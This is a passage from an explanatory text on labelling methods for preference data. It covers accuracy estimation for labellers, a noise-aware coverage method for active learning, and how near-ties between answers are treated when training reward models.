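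OLAS estimates each labeller's accuracy from items with known correct answers. This is possible when labellers judge whether a text crosses a toxicity threshold or contains a factual error, but there is no answer key for which of two accurate summaries reads better. If an experimenter used agreement with the majority instead, labellers with a consistent minority preference would look inaccurate and receive only the easiest pairs.

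### Covering the pool when some labels are wrong

With only a few labels per class, a common approach is to spread them across the pool. One such method, ProbCover, repeatedly selects the example with the most unlabelled neighbours within a fixed distance, then treats that neighbourhood as covered. One wrong label can therefore misrepresent a region that the method won't sample again.

*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) adds a check after each small batch. Several simple classifiers, trained on different parts of the labelled data, predict each label. If fewer than half of them agree with the annotator, the program treats the label as suspect and selects a different example from the same region. Unlike relabelling the same example, this gives the model a new example as well as a second opinion.

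Hard cases tend to cluster, so a program could keep choosing examples from a region where every label is unreliable. Shafir and colleagues therefore reduce the priority of suspect regions in proportion to the estimated noise rate. If 30% of the labels look wrong, examples in those regions count 70% as much in the next choice. The program can still return to a region with one bad label, but it is less likely to use up the labelling budget there.

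They report significant improvements on several image benchmarks with different types and rates of noise. The approach could suit a first round of preference labelling, but it needs a good measure of similarity between pairs. Labels that differ from those of similar pairs may again reflect a minority preference rather than an error.

### Avoiding near-ties

Near-ties are common when people compare good answers. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs as equally good. On the other 57, their choice matched an automated correctness score 72% of the time. If they had been forced to choose in every pair, about four in ten labels might have been little better than random.

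Letting experts mark ties preserves the information that two answers are close, at no extra labelling cost. The training loss can count a tie as half a vote for each answer, as the Chatbot Arena test did with the judges' ties, so the reward model learns that the two rewards are close instead of receiving a random winner.

The quality-gap rules DRTS and DeltaUCB avoid most near-ties, which should protect them from experts' errors on close pairs. But a close pair can be worth labelling even when the error rate is fairly high. If two pairs have equally large feature differences, a 50/50 pair provides more information than a perfectly labelled 95/5 pair until more than about 28% of the 50/50 pair's labels are flipped. If the answers differ only in wording, near-ties stop being worth labelling at a lower error rate.
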